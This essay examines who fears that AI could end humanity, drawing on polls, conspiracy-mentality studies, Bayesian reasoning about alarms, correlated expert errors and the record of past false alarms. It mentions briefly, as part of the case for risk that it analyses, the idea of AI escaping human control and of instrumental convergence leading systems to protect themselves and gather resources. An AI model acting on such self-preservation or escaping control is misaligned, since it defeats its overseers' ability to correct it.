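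The other three studies had some participants think about symbolic immortality, the idea of living on through one's children, work or culture. Believers in a soul then became more resistant to evidence that humanity would end. This makes sense if the reminder made them think about their legacy, which a soul cannot preserve because it needs living people to inherit it. The fourth study's comparison groups thought about their own death or severe dental pain, which helps to separate the effect of thinking about a legacy from the effect of thinking about death or something unpleasant.

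These experiments were small, with 80 participants in the third and 144 in the fourth, according to PsyPost. If the third had two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about ±0.44 standard deviations, and wider for strong believers alone. But the studies suggest that agreement with a prediction of catastrophe is a poor measure of concern about it. A person may accept the possibility of humanity's end because it does not seem very threatening to them.

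### Pessimism without a story

Many people who expect disaster may not have a particular one in mind. In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed more than 2,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They asked how likely it was that our way of life would end, or that humans would be wiped out, within 100 years.

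| Probability given | Way of life ends | Humans wiped out |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 73% of respondents | 39% of respondents |
| 50% or more | 54% | 24% |
| 70% or more | 30% | 10% |

Randle and Eckersley also asked about three responses, which they called activism, nihilism and fundamentalism. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, 48% that the future looks so grim that we should focus on ourselves and those we love, and 36% that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil. Americans were more likely than the whole sample to expect such a conflict (47%) and to give extinction at least an even chance (30%). In *Many fear the worst for humanity, so how do we avoid surrendering*, they attribute both differences to the strength of Christian fundamentalism in the United States.

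The same person can hold more than one of the three responses. Since 78% and 48% add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents agreed with both the activist and the nihilist statement. Some may have agreed with whatever they read, but the two views are also compatible. A parent can think society needs to change but doubt that it will, and so concentrate on protecting the family. People can also move between such responses, as a later article shows. *Bushfires, coronavirus and economic turmoil provoke existential fears for humanity's future* (Eckersley, 2020) quotes the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who had no energy or friends and sat alone at home before she started a school strike, and found meaning in it afterwards. She presumably still feared for the climate, but she now had something to do about it.

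Randle says in the University of Wollongong's *The far future is rapidly drawing closer* that the answers probably express general uncertainty and fear rather than a considered assessment of a specific threat. Michael Mills, who has studied doomsday preppers for more than a decade, thinks the same is true of most modern doomsday fears. He told Axios that Cold War survivalists often focused on nuclear conflict, while today's survivalists worry about terrorism, climate disasters, geopolitics and new technology together. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026) also reports his observation that these fears grew under Presidents Obama and Biden in what has been a right-leaning movement, and eased for some after Donald Trump won in 2016. A change of president has little effect on the danger from an asteroid or a new virus, so some of the fear must come from a general feeling about the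 country's direction.

General unease could explain why people's fears cluster, but not why belief in divine causes goes with less support for extreme action and belief in human causes goes with more. Unease may determine how much danger people see, and their ideas about how the world will end may then affect what they want to do about it.

### What the survey can tell us about AI

The survey provides less evidence about AI than the headlines suggest. Only about 280 of the 1,409 participants judged technological risks, and that category included disinformation, which many people consider serious without expecting it to kill anyone. With 280 people, the margin of error for a correlation is about ±0.12. If the six religious groups were equal in size, only about 47 members of each judged technological risks, and the margin for any one group would be nearly ±0.3. So the survey is much better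 evidence about global risks in general than about how, for example, evangelical Protestants respond to AI. It also provides little evidence about other countries. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that Canadians think about the end of the world in similar ways, but that the research did not test how those beliefs affect their responses to risk.

Each participant judged only one category, so the survey also cannot show directly whether people who fear AI fear pandemics too. But we can use it to estimate roughly how much beliefs about the end of the world could contribute to such a link. If the same combination of beliefs correlates at 0.39 with the perceived severity of each danger, and nothing else connects the dangers, the perceived severities of any two dangers will correlate at 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.15. That is roughly 30% to 56% of the correlation between a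 typical pair of fears in YouGov's poll (0.27 to 0.5), assuming these beliefs affect concern about extinction as much as they affect perceived severity.

Fears about specific threats could also shape beliefs about the end of the world. Someone who has concluded that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI are all severe threats has good reason to say that people may soon bring about the end of the world. Their scores for closeness and human cause would then reflect their fears rather than cause them. The survey measured everything once, so it cannot show whether this happened or whether a prior belief in the apocalypse made every danger look worse. Neiheisel and Djupe think that apocalyptic believers do interpret everything through a prior belief. Such a believer could take a warning about AI as one more sign that the end is coming, and agree with it without having any view about whether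 engineers can control the technology.

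## Who accepts the argument that AI could end humanity?

Most Americans now say that AI could destroy humanity, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

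Fewer people agree when a question asks whether extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI. So more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

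The Existential Risk Observatory, which has tracked awareness of AI existential risk since 2022, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI. In the latest survey, from 2026, 34% of people included AI in their answers.

| What Americans said in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
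| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction (unprompted) | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | Jain |
| It is almost certain that AI could destroy humanity | 17% | The Express Tribune |
| AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | Jain |

### What the questions measure

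These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 2% can truthfully say both that they are concerned it "could potentially" happen and that it is unlikely. Even the "almost certain" group may include people who are sure only that such a disaster is possible.

YouGov's usual question asks how concerned people are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 43% of 1,989 US adults were at least somewhat concerned in November 2023. A comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that this wording is ambiguous, because some people will consider how likely they think the outcome is, while others may report only how bad it would be.

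Naming AI also seems to raise concern. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Later that year it asked about AI in particular, and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Since AI is a technology, the first question should have drawn at least as much concern as the second. Democrats and liberals are not quite the same people, and alarming news about AI between the two polls may explain some of the difference. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, too, more people were concerned about specific causes of extinction than about extinction in general.

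The open question avoids this problem, because people have to think of AI themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory has recorded a steep rise:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

With 300 participants, the latest figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. The rise since December 2025 could be anything from 3 to 17 points rather than the measured 10, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole series. The level is less reliable than the trend. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may use AI more than other people do. They also warn that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and they do not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Elsey and Moss estimated only 9% from a summer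 2024 survey of British adults that used a similar question.

Naming AI is a sign of awareness rather than belief. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may still name AI, and someone who is very worried about AI may name nuclear war, climate change and pandemics first.

Agreeing that AI could end humanity is also different from accepting the argument that it could escape human control. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% who worry about human survival may therefore be picturing a dictator or terrorist using AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though such harm could fall far short of ending humanity.

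### Can a majority belief mark out a fringe?

A belief that most people hold says little about the person who holds it. Suppose that 10% of Americans are committed conspiracy theorists, and that every one of them sees at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. They would still make up only 16% of the 63% who see such a risk. The correlation between the two would also be low. If a is the share of people who hold the rarer belief and b the share who hold the commoner one, the highest possible correlation is

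√[a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)].

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.63, this limit is 0.26. For the 17% who chose "almost certain", the limit is 0.74, and conspiracy theorists could make up to 59% of the group. An unusual outlook could therefore explain much of the most extreme belief about AI, but not much of the moderate one. Similarly, the most popular conspiracy theory in Goertzel's New Jersey survey had the weakest correlations with the others.

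The 17% may well include careless respondents and people who expect every disaster. Landymore reports that the group is evenly split between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and people who voted for Donald Trump. The figure is not unusually high for an extreme belief, since 29% of people in Billet and colleagues' survey expected the world to end in their lifetime.

Distrust of the AI industry is also common. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73% are concerned about human survival, at least 47% must hold both views. Distrust can also lead people to dismiss the risk. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents believed AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important.

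### Conspiracy mentality and dislike of AI

Several studies have found that people who readily suspect secret plots also tend to have a lower opinion of AI. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, gave 298 Americans a questionnaire about AI, a five-item measure of conspiracy mentality and several personality tests. Conspiracy mentality correlated at −0.22 with a favourable attitude to AI (95% confidence interval about −0.33 to −0.11). This means that if we picked two participants at random, the more suspicious one would like AI less about 57% of the time. Adding conspiracy mentality to a model with age, gender and other personality traits explained a further 4% of the variation in attitudes, and the whole model explained 14%.

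None of the questionnaire's 12 statements about AI mentions extinction or loss of control. They include "AI will make this world a better place", "I am afraid of AI" and "I prefer technologies that do not feature AI". Someone could score low because they find chatbots irritating, fear for their job or object to AI-generated art. A researcher who uses AI all day could score high even if they think it may kill everyone.

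Two findings suggest that disliking AI and fearing extinction are different attitudes. Older people in Stein and colleagues' sample had more negative attitudes to AI, but in YouGov's 2023 poll, younger people were about twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. People in that poll who often used AI tools were also much more worried about extinction than people who never used them, whereas willingness to use AI counts as a positive attitude on Stein and colleagues' questionnaire. If age and use of AI predict the two attitudes in opposite directions, conspiracy mentality might too, so its correlation with dislike of AI is poor evidence about who fears extinction.

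Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Towards AI*, come a little closer by measuring fear of AI separately from acceptance of it. They surveyed 281 people in the United Kingdom and 281 in the Arab world, and found that belief in conspiracy theories predicted greater fear. So did an external locus of control, the belief that outside forces determine what happens in one's life. With 281 people, a correlation of only about 0.12 is statistically significant, so the link may not be strong. Babiker and colleagues suggest that believers in conspiracy theories may think "some evil force" will use AI to destroy humanity. That would be a fear of whoever controls AI, whereas the argument for AI existential risk is that AI may be under nobody's control.

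Other research covers harms even further from extinction. In *Investigating the dark side of artificial intelligence*, Montag and Elhai (2025) examine how far people agree with statements about AI's negative consequences, and list conspiracy mentality and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* among their keywords. Crawford's book is about the minerals, labour and personal data that go into AI systems. A person could agree with all of its criticisms and still think that talk of extinction distracts from the problems it describes.

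Trust may explain Stein and colleagues' results better than a general expectation of disaster does. Of the five standard personality traits, only agreeableness, a tendency to be kind, cooperative and trusting, clearly predicted attitudes to AI. More agreeable people liked AI more, with a correlation of 0.22. Neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious and easily upset, had a correlation of −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. If worrying about everything were the main reason people disliked AI, neurotic people should have disliked it most. Stein and colleagues suggest that most people cannot judge a technology as complex as AI for themselves, so their opinion of it depends on whether they trust the people behind it.

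### A scale that mixes plots with risks

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire with 30 items in five groups: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, arms rivalry and world peace, and personal relationships. They surveyed 788 people in Türkiye, mostly students and graduates who found the survey on forums and social media. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.51 with general belief in conspiracy theories and at 0.56 to 0.65 with three kinds of anxiety about AI.

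How strongly this links fear of AI to conspiracy thinking depends on what the researchers count as a conspiracy belief. Their article quotes two of their original 49 items. One says that a few people will secure the real power in a world run by AI, which is a plot or something close to it. The other says that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and "eventually become capable of ruling humans". That doesn't involve anyone acting in secret, and many AI researchers would agree with it. Lin and colleagues dropped 19 of the 49 items before settling on the final scale, so the second item may not be in it. But their introduction also lists the fear that AI will destroy the human species among the concerns that "have turned into conspiracy theories".

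Mixing the two kinds of item can create a misleading correlation. Suppose half of a scale's items describe plots, and their combined score correlates at 0.6 with general conspiracy belief. The other half describe AI escaping human control, and their score is unrelated to the plot items or to general conspiracy belief. If the two halves vary equally, the whole scale will correlate with general conspiracy belief at 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42. A researcher who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that people who fear losing control of AI tend to be conspiracy theorists. The items about losing control would also make the scale correlate with anxiety about AI, since anxious people would tend to agree with them.

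Three features of the Turkish results suggest that the scale measures ordinary concerns as well as conspiracy beliefs. The average score was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 4 for the items on arms rivalry and on personal relationships, so the typical participant agreed with much of it. Scores also rose with education, from 3.51 among people who had only finished high school to 3.75 among graduates, whereas belief in conspiracy theories usually falls with education. And the global control items, where we would expect to find most of the plots, correlated no more strongly with general conspiracy belief (0.44) than the items on arms rivalry did (0.46), even though governments compete fairly openly to build AI weapons.

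Acquiescence could also have contributed, because participants answered all of these questionnaires by rating their agreement with statements. The researchers could reduce both problems by reporting results separately for items that do and don't involve secret, deliberate harm, and by including some statements that a worried person would reject.

### A shopping assistant that acts on its own

Experiments show that the way people picture an AI system affects how much they suspect a plot. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 1,897 participants. They looked at an AI system's autonomy, meaning how far it can operate without human instructions, and its interdependence, meaning how far its interests match those of its users.

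In the first study, 300 Americans answered questions about AI in general. Those who considered AI more autonomous agreed more with conspiracy theories about it (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought its interests matched people's agreed less (−0.19). Agreement was not clearly related to how intelligent they thought AI was (0.09).

The other three studies were experiments. Participants read about a fictional AI system, either a recommendation tool in a shopping app or a chatbot in a banking app. The researchers randomly varied whether the system needed input from users, and whether it served the users' interests or those of the company. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as that governments or corporations used the app to collect personal information in order to control society. These were the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

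| Fictional system | Less autonomous | More autonomous | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping tool (US, 400 people) | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot (US, 400 people) | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping tool (US and China, 797 people) | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Describing the system as more autonomous raised conspiracy beliefs by about 0.35 to 0.6 standard deviations, and describing it as serving the company raised them by about 0.3 to 0.5. In the last study, the effect of serving the company was far larger in China (about 0.8) than in the United States (about 0.2), partly because the description had changed Chinese participants' views of the system more. Still, every average in the table is below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The descriptions made participants less sure there was no plot, but probably did not convince most of them that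 there was one.

These two features closely resemble two premises of the case for AI existential risk, which concerns systems that act without human direction and have goals that differ from ours. Explaining that case clearly may therefore also make a conspiracy theory about AI seem more plausible. This is an inference, because the participants read about shopping and banking, and nobody asked them about human extinction.

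It is also debatable whether the participants were being conspiratorial. The more autonomous banking chatbot could give personalised answers without any information from the user, so a reader could reasonably suspect that it relied on surveillance. This could explain why the chatbot's description raised conspiracy beliefs by 0.54 points even though it raised perceived autonomy by only 0.52 points, compared with 1.44 points for the first shopping tool. Likewise, an app that puts its developer's profits before its users really is more likely to misuse their data.

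Zhao and colleagues' measure combines two different suspicions. Half of the original ten items are claims that governments or companies use AI against the public, and the other half are claims about AI itself, for example that it intentionally collects information in order to control humanity. The researchers merged them because answers to the two halves correlated at 0.78, but the items also share much of their wording and subject matter, which would push the correlation up. A model that treats all ten items as a single belief fit poorly on one of the three standard measures they report (a misfit of 0.135, where Lin and colleagues would accept only values below 0.08). The distinction matters for AI existential risk because only the first suspicion requires human plotters.

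### Politics, religion and expert opinion

The clearest recent change in who worries about extinction is that liberals now worry more than conservatives. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If the two groups are equal in size, the correlation between being liberal and being concerned rose from about −0.03 to 0.17. Ideology therefore now predicts fear of extinction by AI nearly as well as conspiracy mentality predicts dislike of AI.

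The size of the political gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap is much wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". On other questions the parties mostly agree. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes concern about jobs as bipartisan.

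Liberals' concern rose by 19 points in three years, which a fixed temperament cannot explain. President Trump's dismissal of warnings about existential risk may have led his opponents to take them more seriously and kept his supporters from doing so. Liberals may also have become gloomier about everything with Trump in office, much as right-leaning survivalists became more fearful under Presidents Obama and Biden. If so, liberals' concern about asteroids and pandemics should have risen too.

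Religious belief could lower or raise fear of AI. A person who expects God to end the world might think that no machine could do it first, or might see AI as a sign that the end is near. In Billet and colleagues' survey, too few people from each religious group judged technological risks to show which response is more common.

Among people who work on AI, how they see the technology seems to matter a lot. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 111 AI experts fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other as an agent people may not be able to control. The second camp considered safety research more important. Zhao and colleagues described a similar difference in autonomy to their participants, whereas these experts had formed their own views.

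Many of Field's experts had never heard parts of the argument. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument may have made some experts more concerned, but people who already find a danger implausible also have little reason to read about it. Despite this unfamiliarity, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

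### How much of the fear is specific to AI?

YouGov's 2023 poll about nine causes of extinction allows a rough estimate. If each fear combines a general tendency, which affects all nine equally, with a part specific to that danger, and we scale each fear to have a variance of 1, then for any two of them

correlation = variance of the general tendency.

A typical pair of fears probably correlated at between 0.27 and 0.5, so general catastrophism would account for between 27% and 50% of the variation in who was concerned about AI. That share includes any habit of giving the same answer to every question, as well as real pessimism. The remaining 50% to 73% would be either specific to AI or random error.

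In that poll, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI and 10% were concerned about all nine dangers, including AI. This means 78% of the people concerned about AI were unconcerned about at least one of the other dangers.

The growth in concern since then probably has more to do with AI itself. The Existential Risk Observatory's open question allows only three answers, which makes it bad at detecting clustering but useful here, because someone who becomes more pessimistic about everything still has to leave out another danger to name AI. AI could also gain mentions because another danger has faded from people's minds, as pandemics may have done since December 2022. But that alone is unlikely to have raised the share of people who name AI from 7% to 34%, during a period when AI systems became far more capable and the heads of the companies building them warned publicly about the danger.

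## Does clustering count against the case for AI risk?

Clustering is a reason to discount some people's fear of AI, but it doesn't show that the argument for AI existential risk is wrong. Philosophers call an attempt to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological origins a debunking argument. The one about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. People who expect one catastrophe tend to expect many.
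2. Most of the catastrophes that people predicted did not happen.
3. So an expectation of catastrophe mostly reflects a person's temperament, not the evidence.
4. The belief that AI could end humanity is an expectation of this kind.
5. So it deserves little weight.

Critics of AI warnings usually state only part of this. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, likens a letter about superintelligent AI from British politicians and a bishop to a sermon of 1014 in which the Archbishop of York declared the world was nearing its end. Robbins also quotes Mrinank Sharma, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, finds religion in the industry's hopes as well. Kahn first took Elon Musk's prediction that money would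 not matter in 2036 as economics, then decided it was a vision of paradise.

The science writer Philip Ball also tries to debunk the belief that AI could cause human extinction, but he traces it to company culture rather than a gloomy temperament. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball accepts that both are sincere but thinks Hubinger's number has no basis. The article's subheading adds that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blamed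 the industry for years of promoting the idea that its products are beyond ordinary comprehension.

The first premise is true on average, though the correlations are moderate. But the third step doesn't follow from the first two, because people can also expect several disasters for a good reason that applies to all of them, as Hagen argued about plots. Sharma's word "interconnected" could express a general sense of doom or a claim that the dangers have common causes, and the quotation alone doesn't show which.

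### Is the alarm evidence, and is the argument sound?

The conclusion that a worried person's belief "deserves little weight" can mean either that other people should not become more worried just because that person is worried, or that the person's reasons are bad. The debunking argument supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is often a mistake, which logicians call the genetic fallacy. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of someone who opposes smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The objection fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

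Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains when a belief's origins do bear on whether it is true. A belief produced by a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, is probably true. If it came from an unreliable process, such as asking a toy that gives random answers, we lose that reason to accept it, but we don't gain a reason to think it false. That would require an anti-reliable process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

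Another of Klement's exceptions supports the sceptics. Trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life usually leads to a false belief, because most detailed predictions are false, whoever makes them. Debunking a belief therefore returns it to whatever probability it had before anyone vouched for it, rather than to 50%. That probability could be very low for a specific story about the end of humanity.

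The origins of a belief also matter when someone cites the fact that people hold it as evidence that it is true. According to Philip Ball, the US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give this warning. His argument relies on the experts being worried because the danger is real. Klement's analysis implies that one can fairly respond by offering another explanation for their worry, such as the culture of their industry. But the case for AI existential risk also rests on claims about AI systems themselves. Whether those claims are true doesn't depend on who believes them, so explaining why Coxon is worried doesn't weaken them.

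### How much should one person's alarm change our minds?

Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, notes that a statement from an unreliable source isn't necessarily false but is more likely to be. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then hear somebody raise the alarm. The new probability is

P(real | alarm) = 0.10 × a / (0.10 × a + 0.90 × b),

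where a is the chance that this person would raise the alarm if the danger were real, and b is the chance that they would raise it if it were not.

An indiscriminate alarmist might raise the alarm about 90% of real dangers (a = 90%) and 80% of false ones (b = 80%). Their alarm raises the probability that a danger is real from 10% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. A more selective judge might have a = 60% and b = 10%, which raises it to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%. The selective judge misses more real dangers, but their alarm is much better evidence because they rarely raise it when there is no danger.

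The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss almost every danger. In the table, the habitual dismisser raises the alarm about 5% of real dangers and 1% of imaginary ones. All these rates are invented.

| Person | Probability after they raise the alarm | Probability after they stay calm |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate alarmist | 11% | 5% |
| Selective judge | 40% | 5% |
| Habitual dismisser | 36% | just under 10% |

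We learn almost nothing about AI risk when someone who dismisses most dangers also dismisses AI, or when someone who worries about most dangers also worries about AI. We learn more when people depart from their usual attitude. If someone who worries about everything else isn't worried about AI, we should roughly halve our estimate of the risk, and if someone who dismissed every previous scare is worried about AI, we should more than triple it.

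Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a similar point in 2022 with the story of a security guard who assumes every noise is the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job just as well. Judging people by how often they are right can even favour those who dismiss every danger. If 10% of alleged dangers are real, the dismisser in the table is right about 90% of the time and the selective judge 87%. In another of Alexander's stories, a queen punishes volcano experts who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say that the volcano is not erupting. When it does erupt five hundred years later, only the second kind are left to advise her successor.

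People seem to use sources as evidence in roughly this way already. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments on arguments that an idea is bad because Hitler favoured it. People's judgements were sensitive to the factors that matter in a Bayesian analysis. An essayist in The Point reasons similarly about AI. The essayist detected biases in other people who are worried, but not in one particular person, and so now thinks disaster is more likely.

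Most people in YouGov's poll who were concerned about extinction by AI were unconcerned about at least one other cause, so they were not indiscriminate. But a selective person's worry can still be weak evidence of danger. Someone who fears only AI may do so because the fear makes their own work seem important, and would then be about equally worried whether or not the danger was real. Philip Ball's criticism of insiders is in effect a claim that they would be likely to worry even if there were no danger. Resigning over the danger, as Coxon did, is some evidence against self-interest, though a sincere person can still be mistaken.

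None of these alarms lowers the probability below 10%. An alarm would do that only if the person were more likely to raise it about an imaginary danger than about a real one, which is Klement's anti-reliable case. So evidence that fear of AI comes from temperament can remove a reason to worry, but it doesn't justify being less worried than before the alarm.

### How much do a hundred worried experts add?

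Many researchers have warned about AI, but their warnings count for less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula that Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published in 1985. If n equally accurate experts have errors that all correlate at r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

experts whose errors are independent.

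Averaging experts' estimates reduces the errors peculiar to each expert, but not the errors they share. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation r, the average of n experts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones (100/30.7). Adding more experts of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, a limit that *RoPoLL* (2026) also derives. Four experts with independent errors would therefore be worth more than any number of experts whose errors correlate at 0.3.

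This can greatly change how much weight agreement deserves. If 100 indiscriminate alarmists made independent errors and all raised the alarm, our 10% would rise to over 99.99%, because even very weak evidence adds up. If they counted as only 3.3 people, it would rise to about 14%. The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so the 14% is only a rough guide for yes-or-no alarms.

Nobody can measure r for predictions of human extinction, because that requires questions with known answers. The best recent measurements come from AI systems that researchers use to grade other systems' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine such judges, with errors correlated at 0.39, were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Even unanimous agreement among ten judges can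 provide only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

Human experts also tend to agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising sales, and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. These are correlations between forecasts. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so their errors may be less correlated. But experts often have the same training, data and methods, any of which can lead them to make the same errors.

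This r measures whether different people make the same mistake about AI, while the correlation in earlier sections measures whether the same person fears both AI and pandemics. The two are connected if a general tendency to worry leads people into research on AI risk, because many of those researchers will then overestimate the danger for the same reason. In that case, a warning from someone who came to the subject by another route should count for more. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern among 21 AI judges, whose errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and at 0.34 between families. But even 0.34 is high, so a different background doesn't guarantee independence.

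The same discount applies to sceptics. In his 2022 essay, Alexander imagines someone who is 99.9% sure that a threat isn't real, and who becomes 99.999% sure after consulting several experts. The extra confidence is unjustified if the experts only applied a rule the person already knew, that threats like this never happen. The assumption that the world usually changes slowly may be a good one, but sceptics who all rely on it shouldn't each be counted as separate evidence.

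### What do failed prophecies show?

The second premise of the debunking argument appeals to history. In a 2024 essay, Alexander argued against the version in which a critic gives one example of a groundless fear and concludes that AI is safe too. An old panic about coffee prompted the essay, so he called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He compared it to reasoning that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too.

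On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers several ways to rescue the argument. If the example is meant to show only that such fears can be wrong, hardly anyone disagrees, because hardly anyone claims to be certain about AI. If it is meant to remind people of many other false alarms, the critic needs to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, such as those about tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. If it is meant as one piece of evidence among many, the critic needs to have picked a past fear at random, because someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whatever the overall record. Alexander admits that his own side also makes the mistake of relying on a single example chosen because it fits. He had liked the AI researcher Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard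 worked out how to produce one.

A better test would count the successes and failures in a whole class of predictions, but the result depends on which class is chosen. Predictions that the world would end on a certain date have all failed. Warnings about hazardous products have done much better. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of injuries from radiation to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and the one about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. AI risk shares features with both classes, because the predicted harm is on the scale of the prophecies but would be caused by a product.

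In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They concluded that about a third were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive: the 1976 US response to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

The number is so small partly because the definition requires that a government acted and that good evidence later showed the activity to be harmless. It leaves out alarms that no government acted on, including the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that an earlier report of the same research labelled many risks as "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. Because the 88 cases came from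 lists of alleged mistakes, we can't use them to estimate what share of all warnings turn out to be false. But they do show that critics' lists of false alarms can include real dangers.

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In the comments that Astral Codex Ten collected, one of Alexander's readers notes that people who deny climate change cite two such cases, the ozone layer and the "Y2K" fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. But this defence is easy to overuse. Another reader recalls that roughly half of small businesses did nothing about Y2K and also suffered surprisingly little damage. We need evidence that the disaster would have happened without the response before we count a warning as a success.

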